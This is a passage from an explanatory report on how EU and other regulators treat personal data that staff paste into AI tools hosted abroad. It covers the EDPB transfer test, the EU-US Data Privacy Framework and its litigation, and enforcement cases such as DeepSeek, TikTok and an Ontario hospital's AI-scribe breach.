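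Eindhoven was already under closer supervision for other reasons when the AI leak happened. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024), a letter to the municipality about its progress, dates the closer supervision to March 2023. The authority was tracking how the municipality handled retention periods, impact assessments and data breaches, among other things. The supervision was therefore not a penalty for the leak, on which the authority does not appear to have published a ruling. The case suggests that staff may still use public chatbots even when a regulator is monitoring how their organisation handles data breaches.

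### An uninvited notetaker in Ontario

In Ontario, an AI tool sent patients' information to an outside company without anyone pasting it in. On 23 September 2024, Otter.ai, an AI transcription service from a US company, joined and recorded an online meeting where doctors at a hospital were discussing liver patients. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario explains how this happened in a letter to the hospital, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

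A doctor who left the hospital in June 2023 stayed on the invitation list for a meeting because the organiser never removed him. He had signed up with his personal email address, against hospital policy, so the meeting stayed in his private calendar for more than a year. When he installed Otter.ai on his own device in September 2024, the tool found the link in his calendar and joined the meeting without notice. It recorded a discussion of seven patients, including their names, diagnoses and treatment.

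The hospital found out because the tool automatically emailed the participants a summary and access to the transcript. Sixty-five people were on the recipient list. When the hospital told them to delete the email, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left. The hospital also asked the former doctor to have Otter.ai delete its copy, but he did not respond.

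The commissioner's office thought the hospital should have contacted Otter.ai directly, because the hospital was responsible for the patients' information. It recommended that the hospital do so now and change its breach procedure accordingly. It also recommended checking that departing staff lose access to calendar invitations, and requiring the host to admit each participant to meetings about patients. The office issued no orders or fines. The hospital had already blocked Otter.ai and DeepSeek on its network and updated its training.

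The letter does not discuss where Otter.ai stored or processed the recording. It treats the incident as an unauthorised collection of health information by an outside company, made possible by poor access control. Nearly all of the recommendations would have been the same if the company had been in Toronto. Scassa argues in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that other sectors can also learn from the case. Any company with former employees on its calendar invitations could have the same problem, and an office firewall does not stop a tool that joins from somebody else's account.

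### Why the destination is rarely decisive

No regulator in these cases ruled that sending the data abroad was itself a violation. OVIC came closest, naming the transfer rule as one the worker may have breached. The other regulators treated the incidents as breaches of security or confidentiality, or had published no ruling.

One reason is that a breach is easier to establish than an unlawful transfer. If an employee put patient data into a tool the organisation never approved, a regulator can usually conclude that the disclosure was unauthorised. To decide whether the transfer was lawful, the regulator would also have to find out which company received the data, where that company processed it, and whether any legal ground covered the transfer. Even the customer may struggle to find out where the data was processed, as the earlier account of routing showed.

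Another reason is that organisations reported all of these cases as breaches or privacy incidents, so the regulators began by asking how the data got out and whom it might harm. Spies similarly advises employers that discover an upload to establish which data went into which system, under whose account and when, and then decide whether they must notify the authorities. In the EU, an employer generally has 72 hours to report a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An employer focused on this deadline could easily overlook the separate question of whether it had a legal ground for the transfer.

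OVIC's public statement shows that a regulator can regard storage outside the jurisdiction as unlawful and still decide a case on other grounds, so these incidents are not evidence that regulators do not mind where prompts go. The incidents also involved tools that the organisations had not approved. If an employer approves a US assistant without a valid ground for the transfer, the transfer rules may be the main ones it has broken. There may be no breach to report, so breach notifications would rarely bring such a case to a regulator's attention.

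These incidents also don't show how common such uploads are. The Victorian report came to light because ChatGPT had written something so inappropriate that a lawyer noticed it, and the Ontario recording because the tool emailed the participants. But the manager in the earlier example could paste in the grievance file, get a good two-page summary and brief the directors without anyone asking where the file had been sent.

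The known cases also come largely from public bodies and health care. Their staff handle especially sensitive information, and governments often have to explain breaches publicly. A private company may report a breach without being publicly named, like the Dutch telecoms company, or may decide that the risk is too low to report. The number of published cases is therefore weak evidence of whether civil servants are more careless with AI tools than employees of banks or insurers.

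## How EU law decides whether a prompt is a transfer

An EU regulator would have to show that one of these uploads was a transfer before calling it an unlawful one. The GDPR sets conditions for transferring personal data to a "third country", meaning any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but does not define "transfer". There is also little case law. In *Lindqvist* (2003), one of the few precedents, the EU's highest court did not regard personal data on a website hosted in the EU as transferred abroad.

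The EDPB set out a test for a transfer in Guidelines 05/2021. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the regulators that enforce the GDPR wrote them together, so they are the best available indication of how a regulator would treat a prompt.

### The EDPB's test

Under the guidelines, a transfer takes place only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The exporter is a controller or processor that is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
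2. The exporter sends personal data to another controller or processor, or makes the data available to it.
3. That other party, the importer, is in a third country. It does not matter whether the GDPR also applies to the importer.

An exporter can make data available without sending a file. The EDPB's examples include creating an account, granting access rights to an existing one and sharing the password to a document. Connecting an AI tool to a mailbox could therefore count as making data available, even before anyone asks the tool a question. Remote access by a support company in the United States also counts, even if the data is only displayed on a screen.

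The exporter and importer must be separate parties. A company that handles its own data abroad, without giving anyone else access, is not making a transfer.

### Five prompts from Madrid

Suppose the Madrid office is a Spanish company, legally separate from the offices in Montreal and Mexico City. The test gives these results for five ways personal data might leave Spain.

| Situation | Exporter | Transfer? |
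|---|---|---|
| The office contracts with the provider's Irish company, which uses servers run by a US company | The Irish company | Yes, from Ireland to the US |
| The office contracts with the US company | The Spanish employer | Yes |
| An employee does office work in a private free account with the US company | Probably the Spanish employer | Probably |
| A consumer types her own health details into the US company's assistant | None | No |
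| An employee opens the office's files on a work laptop abroad | None | No, unless another company gets access |

In the first case, sending the prompt to Ireland is not a transfer, because Ireland is in the EEA. The transfer happens when the Irish company passes the prompt to the US company, and it may do so only on the employer's documented instructions. If the Irish company ran the American servers itself and gave no other company access to them, the data would be in the United States but there would be no importer.

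An employer that contracts directly with the US company has to find its own legal ground for the transfer. Choosing European servers may not change this. None of the EDPB's twelve examples involves a US company that runs a service on its own servers in Frankfurt, but the test depends on where the importer is, so a careful lawyer would probably still treat the prompt as a transfer.

The private free account is harder to classify. The guidelines' example of George, the employee with a laptop abroad, covers data that he passes on "in his capacity as an employee". A manager who pastes in grievances to prepare a briefing is doing her job, even if she breaks a rule about which tools to use, so her employer is probably the exporter. If she copied the file for her own purposes, such as a private dispute with a colleague, she might be a controller and exporter herself. Both conclusions are inferences,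 because the guidelines have no example of an employee using an unapproved tool.

If an Irish company supplies the free account, that company is the exporter when the text goes on to the United States. The employer has not made the transfer, although it has still disclosed the grievances without a contract.

As in George's case, there is no transfer when an employee opens the grievance file on her work laptop in Mexico City, unless she pastes it into a US assistant or gives the Mexican company access to it. Even without a transfer, the employer remains responsible for the risks of working abroad, such as disproportionate access to the data by local authorities. The EDPB suggests that an employer might bar staff from taking laptops to certain countries.

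### Consumers and the household exemption

The consumer who types her own health details into an AI tool is not an exporter, because people are not controllers or processors of their own data when they disclose it. The EDPB's guidelines reach the same conclusion about Maria, an Italian shopper who gives her address to an online clothes shop outside the EU. This applies only to data people disclose themselves, and the EDPB treats data collected through cookies as sent by the website's operator.

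The provider still has duties towards her. If it targets the EU market, the GDPR applies to it directly, even if it has no office in Europe. If it hires another company outside the EEA, such as a cloud host, passing her details to that host is a transfer, so one US company can be the exporter and another the importer. If her account is with the provider's Irish company, that company is the exporter when it sends her details to the United States. In both cases, the provider is responsible for the transfer, which may happen within a second of her pressing Enter.

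Suppose she also types in her sister's diagnosis to ask how to help. The diagnosis is her sister's data, but the GDPR does not apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Because of this household exemption, she is not subject to the GDPR for that prompt and so cannot be an exporter. The transfer rules therefore do not protect her sister when the diagnosis leaves the country. If the GDPR applies to the provider, her sister does have rights against it once it has the data.

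The household exemption doesn't cover the manager's briefing, even if she uses her own phone and account. A self-employed therapist who pastes in a client's notes is a controller and can be an exporter. The exemption doesn't cover the AI provider either, because the GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for people's private activities, as a recital in its explanatory preamble makes clear.

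### Adequacy and the Data Privacy Framework

Once a lawyer has established that there is a transfer, the first ground to check is whether an adequacy decision covers the destination country. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) gives the standard as protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The European Commission looks at the country's data protection rules, its national security laws and whether it has a data protection authority, among other things. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission, the European Commission can adopt an adequacy decision only after the EDPB has given an opinion and representatives of the EU countries have approved the decision.

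The United States has a partial decision, which covers only data sent to organisations certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (King & Spalding, *Framework Intact, For Now*, 2025). The Commission accepted the Framework in July 2023. US organisations that join it publicly commit to a set of privacy rules, and more than 3,700 were taking part in November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

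The lawyer therefore has to check whether the company that will receive the prompt is certified. If it is, the exporter needs no further safeguard for that transfer. An employee who puts the grievance file into a private account may have caused a serious breach, yet the transfer itself may have a valid ground because the provider is certified. The AI provider's certification doesn't automatically cover the other companies it works with, so an exporter should also ask about the cloud host and any company that supplies web search.

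### From *Schrems* to *Latombe*

The Framework is the EU's third such arrangement with the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner and founder of noyb, brought the cases that ended the first two. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) annulled the Safe Harbour decision in *Schrems I* in 2015 and the Privacy Shield decision in *Schrems II* in 2020. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* attributes both rulings to US surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies in the United States.

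The Biden administration tried to meet these objections with an executive order on surveillance and a new Data Protection Review Court to review complaints about access by intelligence agencies. noyb replies that the "court" is part of the US Justice Department and that its independence depends on an order a president can change at any time.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. On 3 September 2025 the General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected his whole case. It found that the review court provided judicial oversight after the fact. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the General Court also pointed to oversight by US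 inspectors general, congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

The General Court assessed the situation in 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision, so its judgment does not account for later changes. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises this as a departure from earlier CJEU case law, which required judges to consider the law and facts at the time of the appeal. The assessment date matters because the US administration changed in January 2025. Mondaq's *Appeal seeking annulment of the Data Privacy Framework dismissed* notes that the Commission can still suspend, amend or repeal its decision if US law changes. However, this leaves the institution that approved the Framework to decide whether US protections have weakened.

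Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). The Court of Justice had not yet ruled in mid-November 2026.

### The Supreme Court ruling of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026) explains that this constitutional ruling matters to European exporters because the FTC is the independent check the EU relies on to see that participating companies follow the Framework's rules.

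noyb called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision in an orderly way. It counted 259 references to the FTC in the text and argued that the Framework's entire structure had collapsed. The number shows that the Commission relied heavily on the agency, though not that every reference is essential. noyb also campaigns and litigates against the Framework, so its reading was unlikely to be generous.

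The EDPB was more cautious. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the EU's justice commissioner, EDPB chair Talus (2026) pointed out that the adequacy decision describes the FTC's commissioners as removable only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That description is no longer correct. She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects how the decision works, but did not ask the Commission to withdraw it.

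Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, the Framework's director at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Before a complaint reaches the FTC, the company must also respond to it, an independent body can resolve it, and binding arbitration is available. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely agreed but described the matter as under "ongoing assessment".

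Greenstein's answer is convincing about what the FTC can do, but EU law also requires the supervisor to be independent. A Verfassungsblog (2026) analysis argues that the power to dismiss commissioners without cause rules out oversight comparable to the European standard, even if the president cannot give them direct orders. It suggests there may be a straightforward fix, citing the Biden order, which already sets up independent bodies for surveillance complaints. But a fix by executive order would have the same weakness that noyb criticises in the existing order.

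Schrems said in August that his legal team was drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by 19 November. The Framework remains in force in late 2026, and the Madrid office may rely on it if its provider is certified. Having another ground ready would be sensible, because the EDPB expects exporters to put a different safeguard in place if an adequacy decision ceases to apply.

### Standard contractual clauses and the transfer impact assessment

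For most organisations, the alternative is the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The Data Protection Commission explains that they combine general terms with four modules, from which the parties choose according to their roles. When the Spanish employer sends grievances to a US company that only summarises them, it needs the controller-to-processor module. An Irish company that forwards prompts to a US sub-processor needs the processor-to-processor module. The controller-to-controller module applies to any prompts that the US company uses to train its own models.

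The clauses have to be part of a contract between the exporter and the importer. An employee who signs up for a free account accepts the provider's consumer terms, which do not give her employer such a contract. If the US provider isn't certified under the Framework, the employer will struggle to find any ground for the transfer.

Multinational groups can instead use binding corporate rules, an internal code that a data protection authority has approved. These can cover transfers from a group's European companies to its members elsewhere, such as from the Madrid office to the one in Mexico City. They would not cover the employer's transfer to an outside AI provider.

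A contract cannot bind a foreign government, however. *Schrems II* left standard clauses available, but an exporter that uses them must carry out a transfer impact assessment to determine whether they will actually protect the data to a level essentially equivalent to the EU's. For the grievance file, the employer would list the sensitive contents, such as the doctor's letter, and every company that will receive them. It would then look at which US laws let authorities demand data from those companies, how the authorities use those laws, and what remedies a complainant in Madrid would have. If the protection falls short, the employer has to add safeguards or stop the transfer.

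Encryption is of limited use as a further measure because the model has to work on readable text. It can protect a stored backup much better than a file that someone wants summarised. An employer could send less data instead.

The two disputes about the Framework would affect these assessments differently. Klingvall, quoted by Duball, says *Slaughter* mainly concerns the Framework's commercial side and doesn't affect the other transfer tools, because they rely on different institutions. Latombe's appeal is about surveillance. If the Court of Justice found that US agencies have too much access, exporters could not simply switch to standard clauses, because those agencies could still demand the data from the provider.

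The clauses also have a technical gap, because the Commission wrote the 2021 set for importers whose processing is not subject to the GDPR, but the GDPR often applies to processing by a US provider that serves European consumers. The EDPB noted in 2023 that the Commission was developing another set for such importers, which would leave out duties they already have and focus on conflicting foreign laws and government access.

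Importers often need further contracts when they pass data to someone else. In November 2026 the EDPB adopted a statement supporting the use of other model clauses for these onward transfers.

### Why the user's consent is not enough

If neither adequacy nor safeguards are available, Article 49 of the GDPR provides exceptions for specific situations. These include transfers necessary for a contract with the person concerned, as when a traveller books a hotel abroad, and transfers necessary for legal claims. A grievance may well lead to a legal claim, but sending the file to a US AI assistant for a summary is not necessary, since someone in Madrid could summarise it.

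The last exception allows an exporter to rely on its own compelling interests, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. The exporter must also tell the regulator and those people about the transfer. This exception does not suit a tool that staff use every day.

Article 49 also allows a transfer if the data subject, the person the data is about, "has explicitly consented" after learning about the risks. When the manager clicks "I agree" on the provider's terms, she can at most consent for her own data. Everyone else in the file would have to agree separately, knowing that the destination lacks both an adequacy decision and appropriate safeguards.

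Asking them all for consent would probably not solve the problem. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and an employee may find it hard to refuse a request from her employer. An accused colleague might have good reason to refuse, and people who agree can withdraw their consent later. In either case, the employer would have to remove that person's details from the file, which may ruin the summary.

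### When US authorities demand data held in Europe

The Madrid office could try to avoid all this by buying from the provider's Irish company and insisting that storage, inference and support stay in the EU. But the Irish company may still have a US parent. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets US authorities require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if it stores the data in another country.

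European regulators do not treat the possibility that a foreign authority will demand data as a transfer. The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company whose processor is the EU subsidiary of a foreign parent. The subsidiary keeps all the data in the EU and nobody outside has access, so hiring it is not a transfer. If the subsidiary complies with a foreign authority's demand for the data, that disclosure is a transfer. If it does so against the Danish company's instructions, it also becomes a controller in its own right for that disclosure.

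The danger still matters when an employer chooses a provider, because a controller may hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of complying with the GDPR. Germany's data protection authorities took the same approach in a joint decision in early 2023. According to JD Supra, they said that a processor may fail this requirement if its parent or a foreign authority could order it to disclose data, unless it takes suitable technical and organisational measures. The Madrid office therefore needs no transfer ground for the Irish subsidiary, but it must examine much the same US laws to decide whether it may hire the company.

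In 2022, a German procurement tribunal had gone further, treating the risk of US access as a transfer and concluding that a public buyer could not use the European subsidiary of a US cloud company. JD Supra reports that the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg called this legally questionable because the tribunal had equated a risk of access with an actual transmission.

The EU's General Court has since sided with the regulators on this point in *Bindl v Commission* (2025). Thomas Bindl, a German citizen, sued the European Commission over his visits to one of its websites, which the Commission ran through Amazon's network under a contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. During one visit, his data went to a server in Munich, according to a CJEU press release. Bindl argued that US authorities could force Amazon to hand over the data. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing,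 the court held that "the mere risk" of such access was not a direct transfer.

The court did find a breach in another part of the case. When Bindl signed in with his Facebook account, his data went to Meta Platforms in the United States without the safeguards the law requires.

*Bindl* concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but courts are supposed to interpret it in the same way as the GDPR where the two share principles. The case is useful authority for a company that keeps prompts in Europe, although Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists it as under appeal. The court was also deciding whether one visitor should receive damages for a website visit, which is a very different question from whether a US-owned provider is a suitable processor for medical letters.

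A provider that receives a US demand for data may face conflicting duties. National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) explains that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis for handing over data or a ground for transferring it. According to SCL's *EDPB publishes final version of guidelines on data transfers*, a provider that cannot rely on an international agreement may look for another ground, but only in exceptional circumstances and case by case. If a US parent asks its Irish subsidiary for the data so that it can answer the authorities, the EDPB regards the subsidiary's reply as a transfer, and the subsidiary must meet the GDPR's conditions for it.

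US providers have a strong commercial interest in continued data transfers. In mid-2026 the EU court allowed Microsoft to intervene in Latombe's case in support of the Commission, as ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026) reports. But Microsoft is defending the rules for data sent to the United States, which leaves open what happens to data that a customer has paid to keep in Europe. Residency commitments do not exempt a US parent from US law. Before uploading the grievances, the Madrid office should ask whether the parent is technically able to access data in Europe, and whether the provider would challenge a US order and tell the customer about it.

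## What EU regulators have decided about data sent abroad

No EU regulator has yet published a ruling on a case like the manager's grievance file. The closest decisions concern consumer chatbots, a video app, a ride-hailing company and the European Commission's office software. They suggest how a regulator would reason about a prompt, although courts have since undone some of the penalties.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

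European regulators began questioning DeepSeek within days of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. The two Chinese companies behind the chatbot had no office in the EU. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked them what data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the GDPR.

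The authority banned the service the next day in *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025). It noted that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in. DeepSeek was therefore offering a service to people in the EU, so the GDPR applied. The authority found that DeepSeek had failed to answer its main questions, published a privacy policy only in English, given no clear legal basis for each use of data and appointed no EU representative. It ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It imposed no fine and left its investigation open.

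The order also treated the storage of users' data in China as a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep data secure, and did not cite the transfer rules. If that reasoning is right, a provider can break the law by keeping prompts in a country where it cannot protect them, even if the prompts got there without a transfer in the legal sense. Article 32 applies to controllers as well as processors, so an employer that chose such a provider could also be in breach. However, the order covers this point in one sentence and does not explain why storage in China was insecure.

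The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world responded. By then DeepSeek had rewritten its privacy policy to disclose that its servers were in China. It had also appointed an EU representative, but only after the Greek authority forced it to, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. It still stored Europeans' data in China and offered them no alternative.

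### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on the transfer rules in acting against DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025 her office asked the company to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, and on 27 June Kamp declared the transfers unlawful.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) gave her reasons in a press release. The EU has no adequacy decision for China, so DeepSeek needed other safeguards, and it had not produced convincing evidence that German users' data was protected in China to the EU's standard. Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies, and users have no enforceable rights or effective remedies.

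Asianet Newsable reports that Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but considered a fine pointless because she could not enforce it. Instead she used the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content. She reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google, which then had to review the notice and decide whether to block the app. Google said it did not intend to remove it, and Apple had not replied by August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies still offered the app in Germany in January 2026.

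Christakis argues that Kamp may have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Like Maria, the online shopper in the EDPB's guidelines, a German who types her own data into DeepSeek is not an exporter, so there is no transfer. DeepSeek would still have to follow the GDPR's other rules, including those on security and transparency.

This objection is strong for consumers' own data, but it may not answer the whole case. The press release also says that DeepSeek passes data to Chinese processors. If those are separate companies, DeepSeek is an exporter when it sends them the data, even though its users are not. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had passed on prompts in this way. The Berlin press release does not name the processors, so it is hard to tell how much of the finding depends on them.

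The objection is also much weaker for workplace data. If the manager pasted the Madrid grievances into DeepSeek, her employer would probably be the exporter and DeepSeek the importer. Kamp's objections to China would then apply directly to the employer. It would need a contract with DeepSeek and an assessment showing that Chinese law does not undermine that contract. DeepSeek had failed to convince the Berlin regulator of this.

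### Other action on chatbots

Because DeepSeek had no EU office, no single regulator was in charge of its case. Authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, by Christakis's count. Some also warned the public. The Dutch authority told users that if they uploaded other people's data, it could end up in China. A grievance file contains this kind of data. Italy's ban appears to remain the only one in the EU, and no EU authority appears to have fined DeepSeek by early December 2026.

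Regulators have fined other chatbot companies, but not for sending data abroad. In late 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told people too little, did not properly notify the regulator of a data breach and had no age checks. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the Garante's decision the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI. Italy also fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, according to *Data Privacy* (2026), an online guide.

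Regulators have often changed what AI companies do without issuing a fine. When the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI responded within weeks by adding a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. The DPC also took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using those posts. These cases were about how companies used data, and none settled where a company may send a prompt.

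### TikTok and staff who read data from abroad

The most useful precedent for AI tools is a decision against TikTok. The company stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff in China could open it remotely, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). On 30 April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) decided that this remote access was an unlawful transfer to China. It fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied with the GDPR within six months.

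According to Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*, the DPC found that TikTok had transferred the data by giving the staff in China remote access to it. TikTok also admitted in 2025 that it had stored some European data in China, contrary to what it had told the regulator. The main finding did not depend on that admission, since people in China could read the data remotely wherever it was stored.

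TikTok appealed on 11 grounds. On 3 June 2026, Ireland's High Court rejected most of them and upheld both of the DPC's findings of infringement (Mulcahy, 2026, *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission*). *The TikTok Decision* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains the reasoning, and three points are relevant to AI tools.

The court upheld a finding that treated remote access as a transfer, in line with the EDPB's guidelines. The Madrid office should therefore assume a transfer occurs if a support company outside the EEA can open the office's prompts to investigate faults, even if the provider stores the prompts in Frankfurt.

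**The quality of the assessment.** The court held that if the law requires an assessment, "it must be a requirement to carry out an adequate assessment". It rejected TikTok's argument that an exporter only has to satisfy itself that the data will be protected. A regulator may therefore find a breach because of a gap in the exporter's assessment, without studying the foreign law itself. This leaves much of the work of assessing that law to the exporter. An employer that relies on standard contractual clauses and files a page copied from its AI provider's website as its assessment would be in a weak position, even if the provider's country protected data well.

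**Naming the country.** TikTok's privacy policy of October 2021 did not mention China. The court agreed with the DPC that a controller must tell people which countries outside the EEA it transfers their data to. A staff privacy notice that mentions only "service providers outside the EU" may therefore not be enough. With worldwide routing, an employer's prompts may run in any available data centre, so the employer cannot easily say in advance which countries to list. It could restrict the routing or list every country the provider might use.

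TikTok had more success challenging the remedy. The court found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had dismissed TikTok's newer protections, including pseudonymisation, without explaining why they did not justify a different remedy. These errors did not affect the findings of infringement, but they may have affected the corrective orders, so the court set those orders aside and told the DPC to reconsider the remedy.

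The transfers have continued throughout. The High Court put the ban on hold in November 2025, reasoning that the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify. RTÉ reports that the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. After the June judgment, the DPC said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). The DPC does not appear to have announced a new order since.

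Accounts differ on whether the court upheld the fine. Arthur Cox says the court vacated the corrective orders, a term it uses for both the fines and the order to comply. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that the fine stood but its size could still be challenged. Mulcahy delivered a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June.

An Irish judgment matters for AI because many US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in supervising them. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024. An Irish judgment does not, however, bind the Spanish regulator.

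### Uber and the Commission's Microsoft 365

TikTok's case involved data sent to China, but the transfer rules also apply when a company sends data to its own parent in the United States. The Dutch authority fined Uber for sending personal data to its US parent without a valid legal ground.

The closest equivalent in AI is an in-house assistant. A US parent may build a chatbot for all its employees, run it on its own American servers and tell staff to use it instead of public tools. This can prevent leaks to outside companies, but if the Madrid office is a separate Spanish company, any grievance its staff paste into the chatbot still goes to an importer in the United States. The office needs a ground for that transfer, just as it would with OpenAI or Anthropic. Employees may be less likely to notice the transfer because the tool carries their own company's logo.

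The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, held the European Commission responsible, as a customer, for not knowing which personal data its use of Microsoft 365 office software sent where. The Supervisor later closed the case. As in *Bindl*, the EU institutions' own regulation applied, but the reasoning is relevant to private employers too.

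For a company that buys an AI assistant, this is probably the most demanding precedent. The Madrid office would have to find out what data the tool sends, to whom and to which countries, and limit this in its contract. It could not defend itself by saying that Microsoft or OpenAI chose the servers. But the Commission is a large customer with lawyers and bargaining power, and a regulator might expect less of a small firm that can only accept or refuse a provider's standard terms.

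### What the Irish regulator raises with AI companies

Formal decisions are only a small part of what regulators do. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes how the regulator supervised AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies show the regulator a planned product, and the regulator recommends changes before they launch it in Europe.

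The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in those five years. According to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, by May 2026 AI made up a quarter of its contact with companies under supervision, and generative AI accounted for 79% of that. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. The other main concern was companies' reliance on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that does not require consent, to train AI on personal data.

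Transfers were not one of these two main concerns. The report's chapter on AI technologies covers transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but has no section on transfers. The DPC may still have raised transfers with individual companies, and the rule that providers must tell people where their data goes is partly about transparency. But the priorities suggest that a regulator reviewing a new AI product usually asks what the company will do with the data before asking which country the data will be in.

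The supervision also concerns companies that make or launch products. It would not normally reveal that an accountant in Madrid had pasted a client's file into one of those products.

### No fine for prompts alone

As of early December 2026, no EU authority appears to have fined an organisation solely because its staff's prompts went abroad. The Dutch workplace incidents came to light as data breaches, and the published fines on chatbot companies were for other matters. Companies received the large transfer fines for moving users' or workers' data abroad as a regular part of their business.

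That is weak evidence that such prompts are lawful, because only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities end in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine*. A single prompt is also hard to discover, and the transfer may well have a valid ground if the provider is certified under the Data Privacy Framework. An employer that let staff send patient records to an uncertified provider for two years would be in a much worse position, and regulators could fine it under the existing rules.

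### Whether to pursue providers or customers

A regulator that wants to stop unlawful transfers through AI tools can act against a tool's provider or the organisations that use it. Acting against the provider reaches far more people. OpenAI's changes in 2023 applied to everyone who used ChatGPT in Italy, whereas a fine on one Madrid employer would directly change only one office. Providers also choose the data centres, support staff and sub-processors, and customers often cannot see these choices.

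A provider can refuse to comply with a regulator's decision or fight it in court for years. DeepSeek had little to lose in Europe. Its worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, the period when regulators were most active against it. Large companies with European offices are easier to reach, but they appeal. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them. Meta is still appealing against a €1.2 billion fine for transfers to the United States, according to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR*.

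Customers are easier for regulators to pursue than providers are. A German employer has a bank account in Germany, so Kamp's reason for not fining DeepSeek would not apply to an employer whose staff used it. The employer also decides whether to buy a tool, which accounts to allow and what staff may paste into it. Fining one organisation may also influence others. In noyb's survey, 61.5% of respondents said that fines on other organisations would affect their own company's compliance, compared with 67.4% for a fine on their own company. These answers only predict behaviour, but they suggest that a regulator would not have to fine every employer.

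Fining customers can be unfair when they could not practically have known where the data went. It may also discourage them from reporting breaches, which is how regulators learned of most workplace incidents. A sensible regulator would look at who could have prevented the transfer. If staff in Madrid used DeepSeek for months because nobody had told them not to, the employer could have prevented it with a policy and a blocked website. If a provider promised European processing but secretly sent prompts elsewhere, fining the customer would punish the party that was misled. Microsoft's flex routing is a harder case, because Microsoft turned it on by default but told administrators how to turn it off. The Commission's experience suggests that regulators would expect a large customer to have checked.

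## Quebec and the rest of Canada

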